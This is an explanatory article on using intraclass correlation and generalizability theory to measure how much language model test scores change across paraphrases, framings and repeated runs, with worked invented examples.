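# Intraclass Correlation and Generalizability Across Paraphrases and Framings of Language Model Tests

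## Why one wording is not enough to measure a model

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece from the continuations that its training has made probable. Researchers test what a model knows, or what it recommends when a choice has moral weight, by sending it a set of questions as written prompts and applying a rule that turns the answers into a score. Developers publish these scores, buyers compare them, and decisions about releasing a model can depend on them.

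A model's score depends on how the questions are worded, as well as on the model and the questions themselves. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an example. Takemoto reported in 2024 that GPT models, when given moral dilemmas, favoured saving more lives and saving humans over animals. A year later, Oh and Demberg changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the preferences reversed. Turning the instruction to reply in one word into a polite question also changed the judgements.

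Educational testers faced the same problem long before language models existed, because a student's score could depend on the essay topic or the examiner, much as a model's score can depend on the prompt. They developed statistics to estimate how much a score would change with a different topic or examiner. One is the intraclass correlation, a ratio that measures how well scores taken under different conditions agree. Generalizability theory, a more general set of methods, divides the variation in scores among its sources. Applying either to a language model requires asking the same questions in several wordings and recording which wording produced each answer.

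### One item in several versions

Take a test of how models judge the reporting of mistakes. One of its questions might exist in these versions:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A nurse finds that a colleague gave a patient slightly too much of a drug. The patient came to no harm. The nurse reports the mistake to the ward manager. Do you approve of the nurse's decision? Answer yes or no. |
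| Paraphrase | On a hospital ward, a nurse learns that another nurse gave a patient a dose a little above the correct one, without ill effect. The nurse tells the ward manager about the error. Is this a decision you approve of? Answer yes or no. |
| Framing | The same story as in the original, ending: Do you oppose the nurse's decision? Answer yes or no. |

The *item* is the dilemma itself, apart from its exact wording. Each row is a *variant* of it. A *paraphrase* changes the words and is meant to keep the content, the answer format and the point of view. Researchers have to check whether a rewording really keeps the content. A *framing* puts the same decision differently, here by asking about opposition instead of approval. A *run* is one repeated call to the same model with the same prompt. Runs can differ because most systems draw each piece of text at random from the probable continuations.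 A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model should always take the most probable piece, but differences in the computing infrastructure can still change the answers.

Now score every answer 1 if it favours reporting the mistake and 0 if it does not, so that "no" to the oppose framing earns a 1. Three invented models, with two runs per variant, could give this:

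| Model | Original, run 1 | Original, run 2 | Paraphrase, run 1 | Paraphrase, run 2 | Oppose, run 1 | Oppose, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first column shows no difference between the models. The second run shows that C can give either answer to an identical prompt. B looks as steady as A until the oppose framing shows that B answers "yes" every time. A test of 100 such items would yield 3 models × 100 items × 3 variants × 2 runs = 1,800 answers. In practice, researchers store one answer per row, with columns for model, item, variant and run.

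### What varies, and what the test is for

*Variance* is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. If three models score 60, 70 and 80, their mean is 70 and the squared distances are 100, 0 and 100, so the variance is about 67. When the three models are a sample from a larger group, statisticians divide by two instead of three and get 100. Squaring the distances makes variances from independent sources add up, so we can calculate what share of the total comes from the models, the items and the wording.

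Which of these counts as signal depends on the purpose. The *object of measurement* is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart, usually models. A *facet* is a condition of measurement that could have been different. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025; first printed in 1992) gives the example of a writing exam, in which the people writing are the object of measurement, and essay topics and raters are two facets. Brennan leaves it to each investigator to decide which topics and raters would be acceptable, and investigators may decide differently. Researchers can make the same choice about wordings. One may care about any phrasing that a careful test author might write, and another about prompts full of typing errors, so a reliability figure computed for the first researcher's purpose is of little use to the second.

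The object of measurement can be a model's profile over a set of outcomes, rather than the model alone. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured such preference profiles for eight models over 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. The study presented each outcome through five instruments, which were prompt formats for drawing out a preference, with five repeats. The instrument and the repeat were the facets.

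Hung's design is *crossed* because it combines every model with every outcome and every instrument. In a *nested* design, the conditions of one facet occur only with particular levels of another. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives an example of each. The crossed example is a medical exam in which the same two raters score every student at each of five stations. The nested example is a study in which each teacher carried out tasks that no other teacher did.

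Tests of language models often combine crossed and nested designs. Framings can be crossed with items, since any dilemma about approval can also ask about opposition. Paraphrases are usually nested within items, since the third paraphrase of the nurse dilemma has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of a dilemma about a stolen bicycle. If every item appears under the oppose framing, one can average over items to see whether that framing lowers scores overall. An average over every item's third paraphrase would be meaningless, so one cannot separate a paraphrase's general effect from its effect on that one item. Every model should receive the same items, framings and paraphrases, because otherwise a difference between two models could come from their prompts.

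### Reliable is not the same as right

*Reliability* is the share of score variance that reflects real differences between the things measured. If the scores of many models had a variance of 100, with 80 from lasting differences between the models and 20 from wording and chance, reliability would be 0.8. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of reliability. Lin separates test–retest reliability, the stability of scores when the same test is given again, from parallel-forms reliability, which for a language model means consistency across prompts with equivalent meaning. Repeated runs of the same prompt help estimate test–retest reliability, and reworded prompts help estimate parallel-forms reliability. A test can have high reliability of one kind and low reliability of the other.

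*Validity* concerns what the score means. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a valid measure as one that captures the construct it was intended to capture. Lin adds that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, which has to be argued for with evidence, and that an argument made for human test-takers does not carry over to a model merely because the model can fill in the questionnaire. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* uses the textbook example, in a chapter on measuring AI, of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings agree perfectly with one another but are all wrong.

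Testing with only one wording can leave this kind of error undetected. Suppose model B tends to answer "yes". Under the approve wording alone, this habit raises B's score by the same amount every time, so repeating the test reproduces the inflated score. If the test also includes the oppose framing, the habit shows up as disagreement between variants, which reliability statistics can measure. Lin cites work by Sühr and colleagues in which real models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. Consistent answers across wordings still do not show that a test is valid, because it could be measuring something else, such as familiarity with published ethics questionnaires.

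### Why more data under one wording does not help

Researchers usually report a score with a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. The common method divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items, then extends the interval roughly two of the resulting units above and below the score. More items give a narrower interval. But this method accounts only for variation in the items, as if nothing else about the test could have been different.

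Some arithmetic makes the consequence plain. Suppose that a model, averaged over all reasonable wordings, gives the safer answer to 70% of yes/no items. Suppose also that a change in the wording of the instructions, which all items share, moves the whole score up or down with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 3 percentage points. These are invented but unremarkable numbers. With one wording and one run per item:

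| Number of items | Usual 95% interval | Interval that allows for the wording | How often the usual interval contains the model's average over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±10.7 points | 90% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±6.5 points | 61% |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | ±5.9 points | 23% |

The usual interval becomes more misleading as the test gets larger, because it narrows around the score for the one wording that the researcher chose. Extra runs average out the chance in the model's sampling but do not change the 3 points. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual intervals captured the target less often as the number of items grew. This happened both in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models.

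If each item in a test has its own paraphrases, some happen to make the item easier and some harder, and these effects cancel out over many items. But a shared instruction, answer format or framing can shift the scores on all items in the same direction, and adding more items does not reduce that shift. Researchers can reduce it only by averaging over several versions of whatever the items share.

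Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, describes "the problem of one": a study with a single essay topic cannot separate how well a person writes from how well that person writes on that topic, so it overestimates reliability. Averaging a series of such studies does not remove the error, even if each uses a different topic and shows high agreement between raters, a case Brennan also discusses. The same would be true of ten laboratories that each ran a safety test in one wording of their own and reported a narrow interval.

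The narrow interval can still be correct, but for a narrower question than readers usually have in mind. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction for test questions. It separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance over the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so readers can't judge whether an interval is right until the evaluator says which one it estimates. Evaluators face the same choice with wordings. A company that will always use one exact prompt in its product may need only the score for that prompt. But a claim that a model "supports reporting mistakes" isn't about any particular prompt, so it needs evidence from more than one wording.

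### From extremes to shares

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known. The paper reports that changing only formatting, such as separators and capital letters, made the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B on a task differ by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. The gap between the best and worst formats shows that formatting can matter a great deal. But it is a poor guide for planning a test, because it can only grow as more formats are tried and does not show whether the choice between typical formats matters.

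Later work therefore measures the share of variance that wording accounts for. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of well-known tests with typos, padding, added context and paraphrases. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a given model's right and wrong answers. They ran each prompt only once, so some of that share may be chance in the model's output, and they treat it as an upper bound. Hung found an even larger share, with 87.6% of the variance that set the models' preference profiles apart depending on which instrument was used. But those instruments differ in far more than phrasing (one asks for a choice between two states, another for an exchange rate), and the figure rests on five models because three others returned too few usable answers.

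At the other end, Messing tested four prompt wordings of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Because these shares differ so much, the effect of wording has to be measured separately for each test.

Whether an effect of wording is harmful also depends on how people will use the score. Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 70 under the approve framing. If they score 72 and 62 under the oppose framing, a buyer choosing between them would still prefer A, but a safety team that requires at least 75 would now reject A. If they score 68 and 74, the buyer's choice changes as well. Brennan's teaching text uses "relative error" for error that affects comparisons and "absolute error" for error that affects the score itself, and the two can differ a good deal in size on the same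 data. Evaluators therefore need to ask of any language model test whether another wording would rank the models the same way and whether it would give them the same scores.

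## How paraphrase and framing variants are written and checked

To test whether wording changes a score, evaluators need variants that differ only in wording. They write down what must stay constant, produce candidates, discard the faulty ones, have people check the rest, and finalize the set before scoring any model. If a variant omits an instruction or changes a fact, the intraclass correlation treats any resulting disagreement as an effect of wording.

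### What has to stay constant

Statisticians call variants *exchangeable* if nothing known in advance gives a reason to expect different results from any one of them. This assumption lets researchers generalize from a few variants to the many that nobody wrote. According to Messing, exchangeable variants must share the task or scoring rubric, the content, the answer format, the level of reasoning, and the scoring mode, but can differ in word choice and sentence structure.

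These conditions are easy to break by accident. Adding "think step by step" to the nurse dilemma changes the reasoning mode, and asking for a rating from 1 to 10 changes the answer format. Scoring one variant by the model's written answer and another by its probability of answering "yes" changes the scoring mode. An evaluator may have good reasons to study such changes. Messing treats reasoning mode and output format as separate design factors, so their effects are not included in the estimate for phrasing.

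One faulty variant can distort the estimate. Suppose four wordings of a multiple-choice test tell the model to answer with a letter, and a fifth omits that instruction. Under the fifth, the model explains its reasoning at length, a length limit cuts off some replies before they reach an answer, and the evaluator scores those replies as wrong.

If the four valid wordings gave accuracies of 84.0%, 84.4%, 84.8% and 85.2%, their variance would be about 0.27. Adding the fifth, at 64.6%, would raise the variance about 300-fold, to about 80, nearly all of it due to that one prompt.

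Such a failure may still matter in practice, since real users also forget to ask for a letter. But it would be a finding about answer format and length limits, not evidence that a model's knowledge depends on phrasing. Evaluators can catch such cases by counting the unreadable answers for each variant before looking at any scores. Smaller departures from exchangeability seem less serious. In Messing's simulations, prompts of unequal quality biased the projected error by no more than 2%.

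### Writing and checking the candidates

Some researchers write the variants by hand. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, built 20 prompts for each of two labelling tasks, ten in a formal style and ten in a conversational one. Each started from a standard prompt in earlier literature or in the dataset's instructions. Liu varied the length, order and sentence structure but kept the labels and formatting the same.

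One task was to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. GPT-4o mini sorted 80.8% correctly when the prompt told it to "identify the type of answer the question is expecting", but only 54.6% when the prompt asked "what kind of answer are they expecting". Both prompts listed the same six labels, and most readers would take them to mean the same thing. But the second is phrased as a question rather than an instruction to classify, so a model could answer it in its own words. A careful checker would read some of the raw answers before attributing the whole gap to phrasing.

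A language model can write far more candidate paraphrases than a person can. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) had models rate a total of 71 statements from two personality questionnaires on a scale of 1 to 5. Another model, Qwen3 235B, wrote 100 reformulations of each statement, which two of the researchers then validated and improved. The instruction to answer with a single digit appeared before and after each statement, and its wording stayed the same. The researchers did not have to discard any runs in the paraphrasing experiment for invalid answers.

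Later researchers can reuse such a set. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) took the original wording of each statement and four reformulations chosen at random from the set that Tosato and colleagues had validated. They combined these five wordings with five task instructions, five sets of option symbols and five wordings of the persona (a description of the person the model was to play), which gave 625 prompts for each statement and persona. Reusing a set saves work and makes studies easier to compare, but it also carries over any mistakes that the first checkers missed.

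Candidate variants need filtering, whatever their origin. Duplicates, lost negations and missing answer options are easy to find, but changes of meaning are harder, and people should check for them, preferably people who did not write the variants. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends expert review of whether a rewritten text keeps the essential meaning, the tone and the content relevant to what the test measures. Checkers can ask whether someone could reasonably answer the two versions differently.

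The nurse dilemma in the previous section would fail this check as written. The original says "a colleague" gave too much of a drug, while the paraphrase says "another nurse" did. A colleague could be a doctor, and reporting a doctor might seem different from reporting a nurse. Using "a colleague" in both versions would fix this. "Gave an overdose" would be a worse paraphrase of "gave slightly too much" because it makes the mistake sound more serious.

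Lin also asks for evidence of functional equivalence, meaning that the rewritten forms work alike when tested. Evaluators studying wording effects need to apply this advice with care, because if they discard every variant on which the tested model answers differently, they remove the effect they set out to measure, and the remaining variants will agree by construction. They can reject a variant because of its meaning or because the model's answers to it are unreadable, but not because of its score.

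A famous questionnaire may appear many times in a model's training data, so the model may respond differently to the original wording than to paraphrases. Lin warns that such systematic differences can be a sign of recall of published text, and advises against reusing well-known human items word for word. Messing, by contrast, kept the original benchmark prompt as one of the variants, partly to offset the similarity of machine-written paraphrases. Evaluators can keep the original for variety and still check for recall by labelling it in the data and comparing its results with those of the other variants.

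### Kinds of variant

Some changes to a question are much more likely than others to alter its meaning. The table lists the kinds of change from least to most likely, using the nurse dilemma as the example.

| Kind of variant | Example of the change | Doubt about equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Option labels and order | "(A) yes, (B) no" becomes "(1) no, (2) yes" | Very little, if the options themselves stay the same |
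| Task instruction | "Answer yes or no" becomes "Reply with yes or no only" | Little, if the task and answer format stay the same |
| Item paraphrase | "Slightly too much of a drug" becomes "a dose a little above the correct one" | Some, because details of the story can shift |
| Polarity | "Do you approve?" becomes "Do you oppose?" | More, because a person may do neither |
| Tone or role | "You are the ward manager" comes before the question | Large, because a manager has other duties |
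| Changed story context | The patient needs treatment after the mistake | The versions are no longer equivalent |

Individual cases can fall outside this order. Schwager and colleagues regard their task instructions as equivalent almost by definition, but Liu's pair of prompts shows that an instruction can lose force when it becomes a question. Lin describes a subtler case from Strachan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 failed a test about social blunders when asked whether a character knew something, but passed when asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or did not know. The second question requires less certainty, so the rewording also changes the task.

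Rewriting a questionnaire statement can also change its meaning. Besides their paraphrases, Tosato and colleagues made a version of the questionnaires for language models, in which "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". Someone can focus on negative aspects, as a safety inspector does, without being depressed. The researchers rightly analysed these statements as a separate questionnaire and cautioned that the adapted version can't be assumed to be as valid as the original.

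Changing a story may change the correct answer. Lin reports from work by Shapira and colleagues that GPT-4's accuracy on one false-belief task, which tests whether a model can work out that a character believes something untrue, fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. An object on a box is in plain view, so the characters may know different things in the two stories. The drop may reveal poor reasoning, but the stories should count as two items. If an evaluator treats them as paraphrases, a failure to understand the second story will look like sensitivity to wording.

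How to record a variant also depends on its kind. Paraphrases usually form a *random* facet, meaning the ones in the test stand for a wider set. Approve and oppose form a *fixed* facet because they are the only two polarities of interest. A role that the evaluator chose for a particular reason also belongs to a fixed facet. Each framing needs its own label in the data so that analysts can later separate the effect of asking about opposition from the effect of ordinary rephrasing.

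### Why one flipped question is not enough

A common check on a yes/no test is to ask "Do you approve?" and then "Do you oppose?" and see whether the answers are opposite. If a model answers "yes" to both, the result is ambiguous, as Huang (2026) explains in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. When "yes" is listed first, choosing it means choosing the word "yes", the first position and the affirmative verdict at once, and any of these could have produced the answer.

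Changing the printed order as well as the polarity separates position from the rest. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of answers that favour reporting the mistake:

| | "Yes or no" | "No or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | 90% | 70% |
| Do you oppose? | 30% | 50% |
| Approve minus oppose | 60 points | 20 points |

A model that treated the questions as exact opposites would show a difference of zero in both columns. Here the difference is 60 points in the "yes or no" column and 20 in the other. Half the gap between them, (60 − 20) / 2 = 20 points, is the effect of position, which reverses when the options swap places. Their average, (60 + 20) / 2 = 40 points, is the effect of the word, which stays the same in either order. An evaluator with only the "yes or no" column would see 60 points and could not separate the two effects. The mean of all four cells, 60%, estimates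 how far the model favours reporting once these effects cancel.

The 40 points still have two possible explanations, since "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore replaces the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varies polarity, labels and order independently. This takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms. For the nurse dilemma, the answer that favours reporting would have these properties:

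| Question | Verdict | Label | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Affirmative | A | First |
| Approve | Affirmative | A | Second |
| Approve | Affirmative | B | First |
| Approve | Affirmative | B | Second |
| Oppose | Negative | A | First |
| Oppose | Negative | A | Second |
| Oppose | Negative | B | First |
| Oppose | Negative | B | Second |

Every property occurs equally often with every other. The effect of the label is the average of the four A rows minus the average of the four B rows. Subtracting the average of the oppose rows from that of the approve rows gives what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative verdict whatever its label or position. Huang found large verdict attachment in several recent models that seemed unbiased when the options were plain "yes" and "no".

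A single set of forms uses only one phrasing, and incidental words in it can also change the answers. For the yes/no forms, Huang wrote 12 matched pairs for each dilemma, changing only the verb within each pair and leaving the text of the story the same throughout. Using several pairs helps to distinguish a bias that persists across wordings from the effects of one sentence's wording.

The calculation assumes that approving and opposing are true opposites, and Huang calls the two questions "intended complements". But someone with no view on the nurse's decision could honestly answer "no" to both, and the method would record a bias towards answering "no". Evaluators can rely less on this assumption by naming both courses of action and asking which one the model favours.

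### The dispute over equivalence

Even after careful checking, a critic can object that a model answered differently because the questions differed in meaning, since nobody can examine every possible reading of two sentences. Schwager and colleagues accept this limit. They add that exact equivalence would defeat its own purpose, because a model would give identical answers to variants it could not distinguish, leaving nothing to measure. This last argument is flawed because a model can detect that two sentences use different words even when both call for the same answer.

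Their stronger reply is that the variants need only stay within "what researchers might realistically design". If two competent researchers could have chosen either wording for the same test, the published score would have depended on that choice. That is a problem for any claim meant to hold across wordings, even if the wordings differ slightly in meaning. In most of their tests, the largest shifts also came from changes to instructions and option symbols, where the objection is weakest. It is hard to argue, for example, that replacing the numbers 1–5 with the letters A–E changes what a statement about personality means.

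The standard requires someone to decide which researcher to imagine, because competent researchers differ. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the variants they chose and would be sensitive to variants that diverged too sharply. Publishing every variant lets readers judge whether they would have used it. However, a prompt that drops a fact from the story is not a paraphrase, even if a busy researcher might have written it by mistake.

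### Choosing the set and fixing it

An instruction has too many acceptable paraphrases to list, so *ReliableEval* (2025) proposes estimating the average score and its spread from a random sample of meaning-preserving variants. Random selection matters because hand-picked variants can make the estimated spread too large or too small.

The wording effect in the previous section has a standard deviation of 3 points, so its variance is 9. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 variants, tries them all and keeps only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones to "show the range". If the effects follow a bell curve, the variance calculated from those two will be about seven times too large on average. The two variants are useful for finding out how badly a model can fail, but they misrepresent what happens when a researcher writes a reasonable prompt.

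Near copies cause the opposite error. Suppose that 7.2 of the 9 units of variance lie between prompts that different people would write from scratch, and only 1.8 between rephrasings of the same prompt. Ten rephrasings of one prompt will then have a variance of about 1.8, so the evaluator will calculate a standard error of 0.4 points for their average. The true standard error is 2.7 points, because all ten share the peculiarities of the original prompt. Messing had a language model rephrase one starting instruction, and so treats the resulting estimates of prompt sensitivity as a lower bound.

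Using several independent authors or several starting prompts gives a better pool. Evaluators can also divide the pool by style and sample from each part, much as Liu wrote equal numbers of formal and conversational prompts. With equal numbers, the result describes an equal mixture of the two styles. If nine in ten researchers would write formally, the formal prompts should instead receive nine-tenths of the weight.

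The set of variants has to be final before scoring begins, because otherwise evaluators could choose whichever results are most flattering. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across wordings, the best of ten independent wordings will score about 4.6 points above the average by luck. Lin recommends archiving the exact prompts and preregistering the study, which means filing the plan before the study starts. The plan should include the rule for dropping a variant, such as a limit on the share of unreadable answers. If evaluators discover a faulty variant only after scoring, they can report the results with and without it, so that readers can see how much dropping it changes the results.

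## How intraclass correlation is computed and which form to use

Once the variants are final, evaluators give them to several models and put the scores in a table. In an invented example, four models answer the same 50 dilemmas about reporting mistakes. They answer each dilemma in three framings, such as a question about approval, a request for advice and a choice between two actions. The score is the percentage of answers that favour reporting.

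| Model | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Framing 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 14 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 24 | 46 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 74 | 96 | 80 |
| Mean | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The models rank in the same order under every framing. But scores average 20 points higher under framing 3 than under framing 1, and the gap between A and B ranges from 8 to 32 points. Whether these framings agree well depends on whether the 20-point shift matters, which is why the intraclass correlation (ICC) has several forms.

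### From scores to variance components

Analysis of variance, the usual method, treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, a framing effect and a residual. The overall mean here is 50. B averages 10 points below it, and so does framing 1, so one would expect B to score 30 under framing 1. B actually scored 24, which leaves a residual of −6. The same subtraction for every cell gives:

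| Model | Framing 1 | Framing 2 | Framing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| B | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| D | 0 | −6 | 6 |

A residual can come from an interaction, meaning a framing that raises one model's score more than another's, or from chance in the model's answers. Separating the two requires running each model more than once under each framing, because a single score combines both.

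The next step is to compute a *mean square* for each source, which is the sum of its squared effects divided by its degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of effects that are free to vary once the means are known.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 × (30² + 10² + 10² + 30²) = 6,000 | 3 | 2,000 |
| Framings | 4 × (10² + 0² + 10²) = 800 | 2 | 400 |
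| Residual | 8 × 6² = 288 | 6 | 48 |

The multipliers are there because each model mean summarizes three scores and each framing mean summarizes four.

Mean squares are not yet variance components, because residual variation also affects the means. Even if the four models were identical in the long run, their averages over three framings would differ a little, and the mean square for models would be about 48 rather than zero. In general, the mean square for models estimates three times the model component plus the residual component. Subtracting and dividing gives the components:

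- Models: (2,000 − 48) / 3 = 650.7
- Framings: (400 − 48) / 4 = 88
- Residual: 48

### Consistency and absolute agreement

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, define the ICC as the correlation between two measurements of the same target, which here is a model. If framings are drawn at random, two scores for the same model share only the model's own effect, so their covariance equals the model variance component. Dividing this covariance by the total variance of a single score gives the ICC.

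*Absolute agreement* uses all three components in the total:

650.7 / (650.7 + 88 + 48) = 0.83

This measures how far a model would get the same score under another framing. *Consistency* leaves out the framing component, because a shift common to all models does not change the differences between them:

650.7 / (650.7 + 48) = 0.93

Consistency measures how closely the differences between models under one framing match those under another. It depends on the size of the differences as well as the order of the models, so it is below 1 here even though the ranking never changes.

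A safety team with a pass mark needs the absolute-agreement form because the framing can change whether a model passes. With a mark of 60, the team would reject model C under framing 1 but accept it under the other two. A buyer who only compares models can use the consistency form.

Bartko argued in 1976 that consistency is never an appropriate kind of reliability for raters. Shrout and Fleiss disagree, and give the example of a study in which the same judges rate everybody and the investigator correlates the ratings with another variable. Harsh judges would lower every rating by the same amount, which would not change the correlation. The same reasoning applies to framings. If researchers ask whether larger models favour reporting more often, and test every model under framing 1, its low average does not bias the comparison. The low average would bias the comparison if they tested the large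 models under framing 1 and the small ones under framing 3.

Another defence of consistency is that a constant shift is easy to correct. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses absolute agreement to compare human graders with one another, but consistency to compare each model with the human consensus. If a model grades every student 0.3 points too low, adding 0.3 corrects this. The less constant the shift is, the less well this correction works. In the four-model table, framing 3 raises scores over framing 1 by 20 points on average, but by 14 for A and C and by 26 for B and D. Subtracting 20 from every score under framing 3 would still leave each model 6 points away from its score under framing 1.

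### What Pearson's correlation misses

Researchers often check two versions of a test with Pearson's correlation, which divides the covariance of two columns of scores by the product of their standard deviations. This removes differences in average level and also differences in spread. Suppose four models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 under one framing. Three possible results under a second framing give these coefficients:

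| Scores under the second framing | Pearson | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 (the same) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30, 40, 50, 60 (20 points higher) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 (twice as high) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

Pearson's correlation is perfect in every row. Consistency divides the covariance by the average of the two variances, so it falls when one framing widens the differences between models. Absolute agreement falls then too, and it is the only one of the three that falls when one framing raises every score by the same amount. In the main example, Pearson's correlations between pairs of framings are 0.91, 0.92 and 0.97. They average 0.93, which is close to consistency and well above the absolute agreement of 0.83.

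The manual for *icc*, a command in the statistics program Stata, illustrates the difference between consistency and absolute agreement with IQ scores of adopted children and their biological mothers. As the children's average rises from 3 to 9 to 15 points above the mothers', absolute agreement falls from 0.72 to 0.62 to 0.49, while Pearson's correlation and consistency both stay at 0.71.

Human ratings of AI systems can show the same pattern. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement was only 0.53 to 0.57 on the main scores, while Pearson's correlations between pairs of raters ran from about 0.57 to 0.92. The paper concludes that the raters agreed more about the order of the consultations than about the level of the scores. This is plausible, but a consistency ICC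 would have tested it more directly, because it pools all the raters just as the absolute-agreement ICC does.

### One framing or the average of several

The coefficients of 0.83 and 0.93 describe a score from a single framing. If evaluators will publish each model's average over three framings, they need the reliability of that average. Averaging leaves the model component as it is and divides the error by three:

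- Absolute agreement: 650.7 / (650.7 + 136/3) = 0.93, where 136 = 88 + 48
- Consistency: 650.7 / (650.7 + 48/3) = 0.98

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same results without the components. If a single score has reliability r, the average of m scores has reliability

m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.827 and m = 3, the formula gives 2.481 / 2.654 = 0.93. It assumes that added framings behave like those already tested and that their errors are independent, which is not true of near copies of one prompt.

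The average of many ratings can be reliable even when single ratings are not. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), human experts scored simulated counselling sessions. On one scale, the absolute agreement was 0.20 for a single expert and 0.79 for the average of 15, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The 0.20 figure is the relevant one for someone who plans to use only one expert.

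Shrout and Fleiss criticize a study that overlooked this difference. The investigator used the average rating of 30 observers, correctly reported a reliability of 0.90, and then drew conclusions about individual observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. An evaluator would make the same mistake by averaging a model's score over 30 framings and then telling users what to expect from the single framing they write.

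Solving the formula for m shows how many framings would reach a target reliability R:

m = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

Reaching an absolute agreement of 0.95 takes four framings if r = 0.827. But r is only an estimate, and Shrout and Fleiss recommend using the lower end of its confidence interval instead. For this table, the lower end is about 0.24, which raises the number of framings to nearly 60. With only four models and three framings, the table illustrates the calculation but is far too small for planning a test.

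### Two systems of names

Shrout and Fleiss label each form with two numbers. The first number gives the statistical model:

- 1 means that different judges rate each target.
- 2 means that the same judges, drawn at random from a larger group, rate all targets.
- 3 means that the same judges rate all targets and are the only judges of interest.

The second is 1 for a single rating or k for an average of k ratings. *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) uses letters instead, A for absolute agreement and C for consistency.

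In the formulas below, M, F and R are the mean squares for models, framings and residual, n is the number of models, and k is the number of framings. W is the mean square within models. It combines the framing and residual variation, so here it is (800 + 288) / 8 = 136.

| Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Formula | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | (M − W) / (M + (k − 1)W) | 0.82 | Agreement of single scores if each model has its own framings |
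| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | (M − R) / (M + (k − 1)R + k(F − R)/n) | 0.83 | Whether another framing would give the same score |
| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | (M − R) / (M + (k − 1)R) | 0.93 | Whether another framing would give the same differences between models |
| ICC(1,k) | ICC(k) | (M − W) / M | 0.93 | As ICC(1,1), for the average of k framings |
| ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | (M − R) / (M + (F − R)/n) | 0.93 | As ICC(2,1), for the average of k framings |
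| ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | (M − R) / M | 0.98 | As ICC(3,1), for the average of k framings |

The last form is the same as Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that psychologists commonly report for questionnaires.

Shrout and Fleiss link random judges with absolute agreement and fixed judges with consistency. McGraw and Wong treat these as separate choices, which gives them ten forms. Their four extra forms cover consistency with random judges and absolute agreement with fixed judges. They need no new formulas, because the calculation is the same whether the judges are random or fixed, and only the interpretation changes. The forms for averaged ratings from fixed judges also assume that judges and targets do not interact.

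*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) has a useful table of equivalents, but its one-way formula misprints Shrout and Fleiss's k − 1 as k + 1. For the four models, the misprinted formula gives 0.73 instead of 0.82.

### Choosing a form

The choice of form can greatly change the estimate. Shrout and Fleiss apply their formulas to one small set of ratings, by four judges of six targets, and get 0.17 for ICC(1,1), 0.29 for ICC(2,1) and 0.71 for ICC(3,1). An investigator who chose the form after seeing these values could report either low or much higher reliability from the same ratings.

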